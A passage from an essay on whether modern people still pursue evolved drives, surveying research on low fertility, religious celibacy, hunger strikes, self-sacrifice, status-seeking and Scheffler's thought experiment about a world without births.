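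Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tried to decide between two evolutionary explanations of low fertility. On the "adaptive" hypothesis, parents who have few children have fewer descendants at first but pass on wealth and position. If this advantage is strong enough and lasts for several generations, the family eventually has more descendants than if the parents had had more children. Several theorists had built mathematical models in which this happens, but hardly anyone had the data to test them.

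The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed the rival, "maladaptive" hypothesis. It supposes that natural selection shaped people to strive for wealth and status, in whatever form their culture recognises, and to balance the number of their children against those goals. This worked until recently because better-off parents had children who were more likely to survive and reproduce. Modern labour markets then gave people far more room to compete for income and position, so equipping a child to compete became expensive. Meanwhile, nearly all children began to survive whatever their parents earned, and few adults were too poor to have any. Parents still behave as though higher status were worth having one fewer child, although the extra status no longer brings them more grandchildren.

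"Maladaptive" is used here in the technical sense of lowering fitness. It does not imply that small families are good or bad for parents, children or anyone else. Wealth and status are proxies in Kaplan's account, as sweetness is in the account of the taste bud, though much more elaborate ones.

Both hypotheses predict that children from small families will do better at school and earn more. Only the adaptive hypothesis predicts that the family will eventually have more descendants as a result, so a test needs records that extend well past the children's generation.

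### Four generations in Uppsala

Goodman and colleagues started with the 14,192 live births at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and traced 98 per cent of the babies through parish archives. They excluded 139 people who had emigrated for good before the age of 60, leaving a cohort of 13,672. They then used Swedish registers to identify the cohort's biological descendants up to the end of 2009. Earlier studies of modern populations had looked only at the next generation, and some had used peculiar samples, such as men approached at service stations.

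Family size fell sharply at the start of the period, from an average of 3.2 children for the cohort's parents to 1.7 for the cohort itself. The cohort's children had 1.8. For the cohort, their children and their grandchildren, the researchers measured social success by school marks, university entry and family income, and reproductive success by survival to 16, marriage before 40 and number of children. Some measures were missing for some generations.

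The results on social success fitted both hypotheses. The researchers adjusted for the parents' social position, the mother's age, birthweight and several other differences at birth. Cohort members from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than those from families of seven or more, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the range to above roughly 63 per cent of the others. Their family incomes were 0.21 standard deviations higher, and the gap in university entry was 0.96 on a comparable scale. The gaps by parents' occupation were larger. Children of the higher non-manual classes were ahead of children of unskilled manual workers by 0.41 in school marks, 0.77 in family income and 1.41 in university entry.

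Children whose parents were already well off benefited most from a small family. Some of the advantage also reached the cohort's children and grandchildren, but it shrank with each generation. The size of the original family accounted for 2.0 per cent of the variation in the cohort's education, 1.1 per cent in their children's and 0.3 per cent in their grandchildren's.

The results for reproductive success did not support the adaptive hypothesis. Babies from large families were somewhat more likely to die young, as the trade-off implies, but the later descendants of small families were no more likely to survive or marry, and did not have more children. Wealth gave the family no lasting reproductive advantage either. Cohort members from well-off homes had more children, mostly because poor men often had none, but this difference disappeared in the next generation. By 2009, the cohort's grandchildren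 in the better-off lines had fewer children than those in the poorer lines, largely because each generation had started families later.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness. For every living descendant, they multiplied the number of further children that person could expect to have, at Sweden's 2009 birth and death rates, by the share of genes inherited from the cohort member. This share is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and an eighth for a great-grandchild. For example, an 85-year-old woman might have children who are past childbearing, four grandchildren who can each expect 1.5 more children, and two young great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8. Her estimated fitness would be 4 × 1.5 × 1/4 + 2 × 1.8 × 1/8, or 1.95.

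Estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, across the whole range, among people from both richer and poorer homes. The adaptive hypothesis predicts instead that it would be highest for people with a moderate number of children and lower for people with very many. The number of children that would have maximised fitness was therefore far above the cohort's average of 1.7. Cohort members who grew up in families of seven or more also had slightly higher estimated fitness than those from families of one or two, by 0.12 standard deviations.

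The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84, so the number of children accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in fitness. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a person without children cannot have grandchildren. It is more informative that the relationship was linear, because a steep enough trade-off would have made it curve.

These results are good evidence for the first gap, because the Uppsala families gained schooling and income from having fewer children and did not make up the lost descendants later. They are not evidence for the second gap, between what drives aim at and what people value on reflection. If Kaplan is right, the parents were pursuing wealth and standing for themselves and their children, as their drives already disposed them to do.

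### How far the result carries

The Uppsala study compared different people, so it did not observe how another child would have affected any particular family. People who had five children may have had the health, marriage and temperament for it, so their families may be a poor guide to how a fifth child would have fared in another. The cohort also came from one part of Sweden, a country with a strong welfare state and little inequality. Goodman and colleagues expect small families to have larger social advantages in less equal countries, and call for similar studies elsewhere.

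A defender of the adaptive hypothesis could also say that four generations are too few to test it, because wealth may matter most in a catastrophe and Sweden had no famine between 1915 and 2009. But a couple that has two children instead of four will have half as many descendants in every later generation if the families then grow at the same rate. The smaller, richer family would end up with more descendants only if its survival rate in a disaster were more than twice that of the larger, poorer one.

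Stulp and colleagues accept that the Uppsala families probably lowered their fitness, but they give more general reasons for caution about using the number of births to measure fitness. A count of births does not measure changes in the frequency of genes. It can miss disadvantages to later generations, although the Uppsala study looked for these. It also leaves out timing, which matters whenever a population is growing or shrinking. In a growing population, a well-timed birth can add more to fitness than an additional child. Goodman and colleagues observe that in a shrinking population, a line that reproduces early but has no more children than other lines may be heading for extinction faster.

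In *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations*, Stulp and Barrett (2015) reviewed studies that followed the same people over time, most of which reported that wealth increased fertility. They therefore question the common conclusion that people in industrial countries no longer turn resources into offspring, which is based on the observation that rich people there do not seem to have more children than poor people. Comparisons between groups can hide the effect of wealth. Stulp and colleagues mention a study of Mongolia in which people in wealthy towns had fewer children than people in the poorer countryside, but within each area, those with more resources had more children.

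Stulp and Barrett therefore argue against "simplistic claims regarding maladaptive behaviour", but they also find that people seem to have fewer children than would maximise fitness. Their findings suggest that people respond to prosperity by having more children, as selection would favour, but stop well short of the number that would maximise fitness. This is still a gap, but a smaller one than if people no longer used wealth to have more children.

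The global figures are harder to reconcile with the simplest form of Kaplan's hypothesis. If parents have fewer children to help each one compete, they should limit their families most where doing so helps the children most, which in Uppsala was among the well-off. Yet the recent falls in birth rates have been concentrated among poorer and less educated women. Perhaps labour markets have now drawn these women into the same competition, but the Uppsala data cannot show that.

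Imitation may partly explain falling birth rates. Stulp and colleagues report that neighbouring areas, and areas with similar languages, have similar birth rates whatever their economic circumstances. In one study they cite, the characteristics of the people a woman knew could influence her fertility more than her own did. This suggests *cultural evolution*, in which beliefs, skills and norms change because people copy some of them more than others, and not necessarily from their parents. A norm of two children can spread from a city to a village where nobody has weighed the drawbacks of a third. Families in the village would then shrink without anyone making a new judgement about what is worth pursuing.

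### Foragers limited their families too

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that parents have always been able to limit their families, because a newborn dies if nobody looks after it. This contradicts the usual assumption that, before contraception, people who had sex went on to have children. Sotala relies on anthropologists' accounts of foraging peoples. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, fieldworkers counted 54 infanticides in 141 births, many of them to women who had not yet settled with a partner. Foragers have a practical reason to limit their families, since they move constantly and a mother can hardly carry more than one small child.

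Farmers, by contrast, want large families because children can soon herd animals or work in the fields. Sotala concludes that people inherited both their desires and a way of weighing them that responds to circumstances, so they favour small families when children are a burden and other things are attractive. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that growing wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. On this view, contraception let people get around farming societies' taboos against infanticide and brought them closer to the conditions in which they evolved.

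This is a serious objection to the idea that small families are a modern rebellion, and it undermines the use of birth rates as evidence for the second gap. If foragers and office workers limit their families through the same evolved way of weighing trade-offs, a low birth rate can be explained without any value from outside the drives. Sotala thinks even computer games satisfy old desires, such as those for stories, company and feeling good at something.

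The objection is much weaker against the first gap. A forager carrying two infants through the forest might have lost both, so refusing to raise one could have left her with more surviving children. Goodman and colleagues cite some evidence that birth rates in traditional societies are close to the rate that maximises fitness, although they note that other researchers disagree. In Uppsala, the same kind of restraint did not lead to more descendants. An evolved way of weighing trade-offs can therefore work as it always did but no longer serve fitness.

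Most people still want children, as Sotala argues. In a 2022 study that the essay cites, 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. Sotala gives this more weight than the low birth rates, which are recent and may not last. But the study's figures do not show how many children people want, and in a rich country one or two is far fewer than the number that would maximise fitness.

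### Seven goals and a sperm donor

A birth rate depends both on whether people still pursue the goals that selection gave them and on whether those goals still lead to descendants. Dynomight tries to separate these two questions. For the first, Dynomight scores modern people on each of the seven goals in the essay's psychological model. Ten means people pursue the goal as strongly as their ancestors did, and zero means they ignore it.

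| Goal | Score out of 10 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily needs | 9.5 | People work hard not to starve or freeze, but many eat badly |
| Safety | 9 | People avoid violence and drowning, but could do more about road accidents |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could make more friends with moderate effort, and don't |
| Esteem | 10 | Interest in status shows no sign of fading |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Technology supplies substitutes, and other activities compete |
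| Keeping a mate | 8 | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but the comparison with tribal bands is very uncertain |
| Looking after children | 7 | Birth rates are falling, but many people go to great lengths to become parents |

The average score is 8.2. Dynomight says the numbers are made up, so they are one person's impressions and not a measurement. The list sensibly includes only goals that plausibly helped people to reproduce over a long period. If it had treated anything people now do keenly as an evolved goal, including watching short videos on their phones, the scores would have been high by construction.

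If the scores are even roughly right, people still pursue their evolved goals quite faithfully, so those goals must no longer lead to fitness. Dynomight's best example, which Pinker and TekhneMakre also used, is sperm and egg donation. One Dutch man may have as many as 1,000 biological children through his donations, 500 times as many as a man with two.

The example of sperm donation avoids both problems with birth rates. It compares a donor with other men in the same population, so it concerns relative fitness. Other families pay for the children's upbringing, so the donor doesn't have to choose between having many children and having well-equipped ones. Only so many women want donated sperm, so if every man donated, few would gain much. But hardly any men try to donate, and the opportunity is too new for selection to have produced a desire for it.

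Dynomight also gives evidence against a divergence, noting that many people freeze their eggs, endure difficult fertility treatment or adopt at great cost. A commenter on the essay adds that people readily take a pill to have sex without children, but would be horrified by a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood without a child. So people seem to want real children rather than a pleasant sensation, which brings this desire closer to fitness than the liking for sugar is.

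Adoption shows that the drive to look after a child still doesn't fully track fitness. Parents who adopt an unrelated baby may satisfy that drive completely, but doing so adds nothing to their inclusive fitness. Dynomight rightly counts their effort as evidence that a drive is still strong. Yet the drive and fitness diverge here without any contraceptive, and without the parents having to override anything they want.

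### Choosing fewer children, or ending up with fewer

Birth control use and falling birth rates don't show whether people with small families have the number of children they want. For a 2025 report, the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) surveyed about 14,000 people in 14 countries, and many of them expected to have fewer children than they wanted. A woman who wants three children but expects to stop at one because of her rent has not freely chosen something else over a larger family. She lowers the birth rate as much as a woman who only wants one child, but her small family is not evidence that her values have diverged from her drives.

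*The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin, 2025) describes another obstacle. As women gained more independence, they had more to gain from leaving the old division of labour at home, while men often had more to gain from keeping it. Some women with careers who see little chance that men will change have no children, and others delay, often for too long. A couple can end up with fewer children than either partner wanted because they could not agree on who would do the work at home.

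Constraints may not be the whole explanation. Aris points to Singapore, which has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 budget year. Its total fertility rate fell from 1.24 a decade ago to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. The decline makes it harder to believe that prosperity by itself would give people the families they say they want. Money may still matter, since the rate might have been even lower without earlier help, and the latest spending has hardly had time to work.

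Kearney and Levine put more weight on what people want. They attribute the decline in high-income countries to "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has become less central to adult life. Norms about work, parenting, gender roles and leisure have changed, and people have more things to do and buy. This comes closer to the second gap, but priorities can shift without much reflection. Someone who skips a third child to take foreign holidays may have followed one drive instead of another, or copied their friends.

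Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are less confident about preferences. They find that smartphones and house prices explain too little, so they turn to changes in preferences and norms "more by elimination than by conviction". They conjecture that modernity itself is the cause, though they call this speculative. In their account, a society of large organisations and formal credentials makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have no children. It also creates a mismatch between women's position outside the home and men's position inside it.

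If they are right, technological civilisation lowers birth rates by making children harder to combine with education and work, and this would happen even if nobody valued civilisation. A clerk in a large firm may have only one child because of the years she spent on qualifications and the hours she works, whether or not she cares if the firm, or the society that depends on such firms, outlasts her.

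Stulp and colleagues note that a growing number of people who could afford children have actively and happily decided to remain child-free, and that classic models in behavioural ecology struggle to explain this. These people are the best candidates for the second gap in the fertility literature, but their choice alone does not show why they made it. Three surgeons who never have children look the same in birth statistics, though one may love the work for its own sake, another may want the standing that goes with it, and the third may never have felt much wish for a child.

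## When do people act against the drives themselves?

People who use contraception still satisfy their sex drive, and a couple who stop at one child may only be following one drive instead of another. The second gap is between what drives aim at and what people value on reflection. To find it, we need people who frustrate a strong drive without satisfying other drives by doing so. The most likely candidates are monks and nuns who never have sex, prisoners who refuse to eat, and people who die for a cause or for strangers.

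### A son in the monastery

Lifelong celibacy seems to go against both lust and fitness. In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022) tested whether it could still increase fitness. In 2017 they surveyed 21 villages of Amdo Tibetans, who farm and herd yaks and sheep in Gansu Province in western China. They interviewed the heads of 530 households and built family trees covering almost 7,000 living and dead people, including 268 living Buddhist monks. Until recently, families there often sent a son to the local monastery. The researchers write in The Conversation that up to one boy in seven once became a monk.

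Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and about as many as only sons. Women with a monk brother-in-law had their first child 1.3 years earlier than other women. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one. These comparisons allowed for decade of birth, village, distance from the county capital and the number of yaks the household owned. Monks do not inherit, so their brothers probably inherit more, which helps them marry and raise children.

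von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, replied that a benefit to the brothers is not enough. If one of two sons becomes a monk, the other must have twice the usual number of children to make up the loss, and 1.75 times falls short. They also objected that the comparison of grandchildren included men with only one son, who would rarely have sent him away.

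Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, reran that comparison on the 236 men with at least two sons. Fathers of monks still had about 14 per cent more grandchildren, but the margin of error ran from 14 per cent fewer to 51 per cent more. On the other objection, they pointed out that monks are usually younger sons, who tend to have few children anyway. Younger brothers in the sample averaged 0.45 children and first-born sons 1.08. First-borns whose only younger brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as first-borns whose only younger brother was not. By these figures, a family with a monk has more grandchildren as long as younger brothers have less than 59 per cent as many children as first-borns. In the survey they had 42 per cent as many. But some of the men were still in their teens or twenties, and younger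 brothers are more likely to be among them, so the 42 per cent may well rise.

The evidence therefore suggests that a family loses few descendants, and perhaps none, when a son becomes a monk, but it does not establish that the family gains any. Micheletti and colleagues add that fathers of monks should have no advantage if families had already settled on the best proportion of monks. Their hypothesis is thus compatible with the data whether or not these fathers have an advantage, which makes it harder to test on one population.

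A comparison of 352 societies gives this explanation some further support. In *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) searched ethnographic records and found lifelong religious celibacy in 51 of them. It was less common where men could have several wives, and probably more common where families handed down land. Monks were more likely where the groom's family paid for a marriage, and nuns where the bride's family did, as one would expect if parents used monasteries and convents to save on marriage payments. The evidence about nuns was weaker, and marriage payments hardly predicted whether a society had celibacy at all.

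### Who decides that a boy becomes a monk

Parents in the Gansu villages usually sent a boy away when he was between seven and ten, so they made or heavily influenced the decision, and the boy was too young to have weighed sexual desire against anything else.

Selection can also favour different choices for parents and sons. Suppose a boy would have had two children, but his becoming a monk lets his brothers have three more between them. His parents lose two grandchildren and gain three. The boy loses two children, who would each have carried half his genes, and gains three nieces and nephews, who each carry a quarter. Weighted by shared genes, he loses 1 and gains 0.75. Micheletti and colleagues found the same conflict in a mathematical model. Celibacy could become fairly common only if it helped the monks' brothers and if parents made the decision. If monks only stayed out of the competition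 for wives, selection never favoured celibacy, because much of the benefit went to men outside the family.

Celibacy that seems to work against a monk's genes may thus be a family strategy that benefits his relatives. But the grown monk still lives without sex, however his brothers' families fare, whereas a couple on the pill satisfies the sex drive while avoiding children. We cannot infer from the number of his nephews whether he stays out of conviction, habit or fear of disgrace, and the survey questioned heads of households, not monks. An adult who chose the monastery, or who could easily leave and didn't, would be better evidence of a reflective value.

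### Refusing food

Hunger strikers are mostly adults, and they have to keep refusing food. *Medical and Ethical Aspects of Hunger Strikes in Custody* (Reyes, 1998) draws on visits to prisoners for the International Committee of the Red Cross. Many "hunger strikers" refuse food out of anger and don't intend to risk their health. Others fast for a definite purpose and are willing to die for it, though they don't want to. Reyes compares them to soldiers who charge a heavily defended position.

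Very few hunger strikers fast until they die. Biggs estimates in *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923* that at least 10,000 Irish republicans went on hunger strike from 1916 to 1923, of whom six died. Connell counts at least seven deaths from 1913 to 1922. In the vast majority of strikes, either the prisoner or the government backed down. Strikes like the one in Northern Ireland's Maze prison in 1981, in which ten men died, are famous partly because they are unusual.

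Some strikers have little choice. Reyes met prisoners whose leaders had "volunteered" them, and warns that taunts from guards can trap a striker who might otherwise have compromised. For the same reason, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* tells doctors to find out what each striker really intends, especially when several prisoners fast together.

A fast can also serve survival. Ynet's *Iran prison hunger strike* (2026) reported that at least 1,500 prisoners on death row at Ghezel Hesar had refused food for two weeks to protest a surge in executions. A condemned man who fasts to prevent his own hanging accepts hunger in the hope of staying alive. He may also care about the other prisoners, but his fast does not show that he puts them above his own life.

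### Is there a single drive to survive?

If selection gave people separate appetites instead of a wish for descendants, it probably did not give them one general wish to stay alive either. Hunger, thirst, pain, breathlessness and the fear of heights respond to different cues, and a person can act against one without triggering the rest. Someone who starves to death for a cause has therefore probably overridden hunger rather than a general survival drive.

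Hunger strikes depend on hunger fading well before starvation kills. Live Science, citing guidance from California's prison health service, says that hunger pangs usually disappear after two or three days. A healthy person is at little risk of dying from malnutrition for at least six to eight weeks. So for much of a long fast, hunger is weak or absent even as the body deteriorates. Refusing water as well can kill within seven to fourteen days. Reyes always managed to talk prisoners out of refusing water, partly by explaining that a strike needs time to attract attention. Nobody can protest by holding their breath, because they would faint and start breathing again.

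In the fifth week of a hunger strike, the main motive for eating may be the thought of death, which takes some reflection. A striker who wants to see a daughter grow up has a considered reason to eat as well as a considered reason to refuse, so a conflict between the cause and survival is not simply a conflict between thought and instinct. To judge whether someone acted against the drives, we have to ask which fears and appetites the person acted against, and how strong they were at the time.

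### Devoted actors

Other researchers have asked people what they would be willing to do for a group or a belief. The anthropologist Scott Atran and his colleagues study *devoted actors*, whom *What Sustains Wars* defines as people who share cherished values with a group to which they feel viscerally united. The paper says that such people are especially likely to make great sacrifices.

The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues call that feeling of unity *identity fusion*. In one test, people see pictures of a small circle, which stands for "Me", and a larger one, which stands for the group or the value. The circles overlap by different amounts, and people choose the picture that fits them best. Those who choose the one with the small circle wholly inside the larger one count as fused. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse has studied how shared suffering can bring about fusion. *Shared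 dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* concludes that the effect can fade.

*The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* reports a survey of campaigners at demonstrations about Britain's departure from the European Union. Over 70 per cent were fused with their group, compared with 41 per cent in Swann's original study. Fused campaigners were more willing to say that they would fight for the group, or die to save a fellow member. The campaigners answered during protests, with opponents nearby, which may well have raised the figures.

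*Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* reports six online surveys that compared identity fusion with sacred values and moral convictions. All three correlated with approval of fighting and dying for a cause, but fusion was the best predictor when the researchers analysed them together. They warn that this may be only because their questionnaire for fusion was better than those for the other two.

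Research on prisoners suggests a larger role for values. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* compared about 210 prisoners in four groups. The jihadists were more willing than the others to make costly sacrifices in prison. They were also the only ones who would sacrifice more for a value, their religion, than for their group, Muslims. The differences were modest, explaining around 5 per cent of the variation in the answers.

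These studies measure what people say they would do. Campaigners can say they would die for a cause without enduring any hardship, so their answers are weaker evidence about frustrated drives than a single real fast.

### Comrades as imagined kin

Kin selection offers an evolutionary explanation for why people risk their lives for close relatives. A gene that makes its carriers do this can spread because the relatives often carry it too. Someone who dies to save three brothers loses one set of their own genes and saves the equivalent of one and a half, whereas dying for three unrelated soldiers saves almost none.

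People cannot directly see who shares their genes, so they may have inherited a readiness to make sacrifices for anyone who shows the usual signs of kinship, such as a shared childhood or shared hardship. Armies provide some of these signs, and nations add talk of a motherland and her sons. *What Sustains Wars* describes such groups as imagined kin. Natural selection may also have favoured bonds between unrelated companions, if ancestors who fought for one another were more likely to survive.

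On this account, dying for comrades is like eating too much sugar. The drive works as it did in the past, but it is now directed at people who are not relatives. That would be an example of the first gap, and it could happen without the soldier reflecting at all.

The explanation fits loyalty to a platoon better than loyalty to democracy, because democracy is an idea rather than a group of people one has lived with. But a value can also mark membership in a group. Among the jihadist prisoners, shared values were the only factor that correlated with fusion with other Muslims; shared experiences, good or bad, did not. Their answers about religion may therefore also have expressed loyalty to other believers.

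Sacrifices for strangers are harder to explain as defence of a group. A passer-by who drowns trying to save an unknown child may have jumped in before thinking about it. A family that hides strangers from a murderous government for a year has time to think about the danger and has to keep accepting it. Their sacrifice is much better evidence of a reflective value, though sympathy may still explain much of it.

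### Does a value win, or another drive?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that reason can tell people what is true and how to get what they want, but cannot move them by itself, so only another passion can hold a passion in check. He therefore rejected the view, common in ordinary talk of willpower, that people who act against their drives defeat desire by judgement. On a Humean reading, loyalty, pride and the dread of shame outweighed hunger and fear in the men who died in the Maze, and an idea alone would not have moved them. Biggs describes a mechanism of this kind, in which strikers use the shame they would feel on surrendering to offset their hunger pangs.

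But Hume's "passions" include calm desires as well as drives. People mistake calm desires, such as a settled concern for justice, for reason because they feel so little agitation. So the second gap could exist even if Hume is right about motivation. A person might come to want prison reform by thinking about prisons, and that desire might then outweigh their hunger. To show that there is no such gap, one would have to show that the motive that outweighs a drive is always itself an evolved one, such as loyalty, desire for status or fear of shame.

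That claim has no content if we judge the strength of a drive by the outcome. If the hunger striker eats, we say hunger was stronger, and if not, we say loyalty was. The claim needs to predict what the striker will do.

One way to test whether shame keeps a hunger striker fasting is to offer him a way out that involves no disgrace. If it does, he should take the offer. Reyes saw this happen in Latin America, where some prisoners discreetly asked doctors to move them to the sick-bay so they could eat without losing face. In Northern Ireland in 1981, families could ask doctors to save a striker who could no longer refuse, which would have let him live without surrendering. Yet some of the men told their families that they would never forgive them for it. Fear of being seen to give in does not easily explain that, although loyalty to the other strikers might.

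A hunger striker can be sincere and still feel relieved to survive. Reyes describes a political prisoner in the Caucasus whom doctors force-fed once he was too weak to resist. He protested vehemently that they had ignored his wishes, then quietly admitted he was happy to be alive. Someone who was willing to die for a cause but never wanted to die could honestly say both.

To rule out loyalty as a motive as well, we could tell hunger strikers that the fast was harming their cause while their comrades still admired it. We would expect those who cared most about the cause to stop and those who cared most about their comrades to continue. But hunger could also lead strikers to stop, so we could not be sure that the argument had persuaded them.

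A conscientious objector who goes to prison against the wishes of family, friends and church avoids that difficulty. Refusing to fight may save the objector's life in wartime, so the best example is an objector who turned down a safe desk job in the army. This person gives up comfort, company and social standing all at once, and it is hard to name a drive that gains from it. A Humean who believes that evolved motives always win could still suggest that the objector wants God's approval or the respect of later generations. That suggestion is worth testing if it comes with a prediction, such as that an objector who loses their faith in prison will agree to serve.

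## Do people value technological civilisation for itself?

Hardly anyone has sacrificed for technological civilisation as such in the way that people have gone to prison for peace or starved for a nation. Many, though, have spent their working lives on parts of it, such as a telescope, a vaccine or a court. Three explanations of their work are plausible. They may have used civilisation to get what their biological drives already make them want, such as food, safety and status. They may have valued it, or their part of it, for its own sake. Or civilisation may have grown without anyone choosing it, because people copied their neighbours and sometimes improved on what they copied.

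The same hospital could have surgeons who want status, a founder who cared about medicine for its own sake, and routines that built up over a century without a plan. But at least some people must value civilisation for its own sake if it is to be a value that biological drives do not share.

### Working for admiration

People who want their children to survive have good reason to want clean water, fertiliser and antibiotics, and to pay for the laboratories these depend on. Hunger and fear do not so easily explain why somebody spends thirty years studying distant galaxies, though the desire for status might.

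Eli Tyre's post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that the drive for status survived the change to modern life intact. People recognise high status whether it comes from money, technical skill, military success or citations, and they pursue it through decades-long careers that their ancestors could not have imagined. Male sexual attraction, by contrast, responds to visible features even when a man knows that the woman is infertile. Nobody can list the sights and sounds that make up status, and people compete for reputation on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. Tyre later called the original post badly written and narrowed the claim to say that evolution can give people an abstract idea as a long-term aim, and not only a taste for particular sensations.

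There is independent evidence that status helped people to reproduce. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) tested whether status mattered less among foragers, who tend to be more equal than farmers and herders. Men with higher status had somewhat greater reproductive success, and the effect was not significantly smaller among foragers.

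Scientific institutions make good use of the drive to be admired. They give credit to whoever publishes a result first, and posts and prizes to those with the most credit. A chemist who wants only to be admired must therefore find something out, describe it so that others can check it, and let rivals build on it. Generations of such chemists could add to chemical knowledge for centuries even if none of them cared whether chemistry continued after their deaths.

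Commenters on the post doubted that there is a single drive for status. Steven Byrnes suggested that people feel rewarded when somebody else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good while thinking about them, and that the reward later spreads to similar situations, such as online conversation. People could get this reward without gaining status, for example by becoming hooked on flattering digital friends. Another commenter thought most people have a collection of motives loosely related to status, and that nobody has defined the target well enough to check whether people aim at it. Tyre had raised a related worry in a footnote, that we may be calling whichever forms of status people still pursue "status". These doubts weaken the claim that evolution hit its target precisely, but they barely affect the explanation of chemistry, which requires only that the chemist wants admiration, whatever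 that desire consists of.

A more serious difficulty is that people have to admire chemistry before a chemist can win admiration by doing it. They may admire it because they want medicines, which is a survival motive. That explanation works less well for cosmology, which produces no medicines. People could admire cosmologists only because others do, and that convention might sustain itself, but it would not explain why people came to admire cosmology rather than memorising telephone directories. Curiosity might explain it, and curiosity is also an inherited motive. A combination of drives can therefore account for a great deal of science. People ask questions out of curiosity, work long hours for status and provide much of the money because they fear disease. So someone who would be sorry to lose the science even if their reputation were safe may only be curious.

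### Freud's bargain

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, also treated civilisation largely as a means, and in 1930 he described what he thought people give up for it. In his account, people get their most intense happiness from satisfying their instincts, above all the sexual ones, but life in large groups limits that satisfaction. They must avoid incest, marry only one partner and accept many other restrictions. They must also hold back their aggression, because they are tempted to exploit, rob and hurt one another, and a shared interest in work is too weak to stop them. Civilisation therefore has to tie people together by affection as well, and Freud believed that this takes energy from their sexual lives. He used the term *sublimation* for satisfying an instinct in another way, such as through art or science. He thought civilised people have exchanged some of their chances of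 happiness for some security, and that the strain makes a number of them neurotic.

If this is right, civilisation conflicts with some human drives but serves another, the wish for safety. People satisfy that wish at the expense of lust and aggression, which is a conflict among drives and gives no evidence of the second gap. How much people give up also doesn't show that they value what they get for its own sake, since a shopkeeper may pay heavily for protection and resent every payment.

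Freud's least convincing assumption is that each person has a limited stock of mental energy, so that whatever goes into cultural work must come out of love and sex. If so, science should slow where sexual rules relax. Since 1930, most rich countries have dropped many of those rules and contraception has made sex without children much easier, yet science has continued to grow. Education and money may have hidden the effect, but there is no obvious sign of the shortage his theory predicts. His point about aggression does not depend on this assumption and holds up better, since courts and police do stop people from taking revenge they want.

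Freud also noticed that people expect a civilised country to have useless things, such as flowers in windows and parks, and that they look down on a place without beauty. He concluded that usefulness could not fully explain these expectations. He supposed that art, religion and philosophy must meet some powerful human need, but that leaves open whether the need is an inherited drive.

### A world without births

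The philosopher Samuel Scheffler devised a thought experiment that comes closer to testing whether people value what will outlast them. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean other people's lives after one's own death. He first asks his audience to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would be horrified, but part of the horror would be for friends and children who would die young. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no one has been born for more than twenty-five years, so humanity will die out without anyone dying early.

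In the novel, most people sink into apathy, and even sex loses its appeal. Scheffler does not insist on these details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to take part in them and stop caring about them. This applies especially to cancer research, because success may lie far in the future and the benefit comes from saving many people over a long time. Writing for later readers or trying to keep a tradition going would also lose much of its point.

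Everyone now alive will die, and governments do not treat this as a crisis. Scheffler's infertile world differs from ours only in that no new people will be born, and he expects its inhabitants to see this as a catastrophe. He concludes that in some respects the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to people than their own survival.

Scheffler considers several ways of explaining the dismay without this conclusion. People might be reacting to a broken expectation, since they grew up believing that humanity would continue. He replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities too. They might also fear an old age with nobody to feed or nurse them. He finds it incredible that they would face the end of humanity calmly even if robots guaranteed their comfort. Or perhaps the future is like oxygen, only something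 people need in order to care about other things. But people would regard the absence of future patients as a reason why cancer research is less worthwhile, and they do not regard a lack of oxygen that way.

Status can explain some of the dismay, because the public might stop admiring medical research in an infertile world. We can set this aside by supposing that only one cancer researcher knows what is coming. Her colleagues still admire her and she can expect thirty years of prizes, so if she wanted only status, the news should make little difference to her work. If the work now seems to her to have lost most of its point, she must also have wanted something else, such as for people to use the cure after her death. Many researchers would probably feel that their work had lost most of its point, although nobody can run the experiment and people are poor at predicting their own feelings.

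The desire to have and look after children raises a similar problem, since an infertile world frustrates it completely. Scheffler says that an evolutionary explanation of parental love would not make the love any less real, which is true but does not tell us whether dismay at an infertile world comes from a drive. Asking people who have never wanted children would tell us more. If the prospect appals them as much as it does would-be parents, a frustrated parental drive is not a good explanation of the dismay.

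### Humanity or civilisation?

The infertility scenario ends humanity and civilisation together, so people might be dismayed at losing humanity but indifferent to losing civilisation. Suppose instead you know that births will continue, but that within a century of your death people will lose science, industry and large institutions, and live in small bands. They will be as healthy and happy as people are now. Parents would still have a reason to bring up children, and people would still sing, but work in particle physics would come to nothing. Someone who considered this a great loss, even though nobody would be worse off, would value technological civilisation for more than the comfort it brings. Others might not mind the loss and still care very much that humanity continues.

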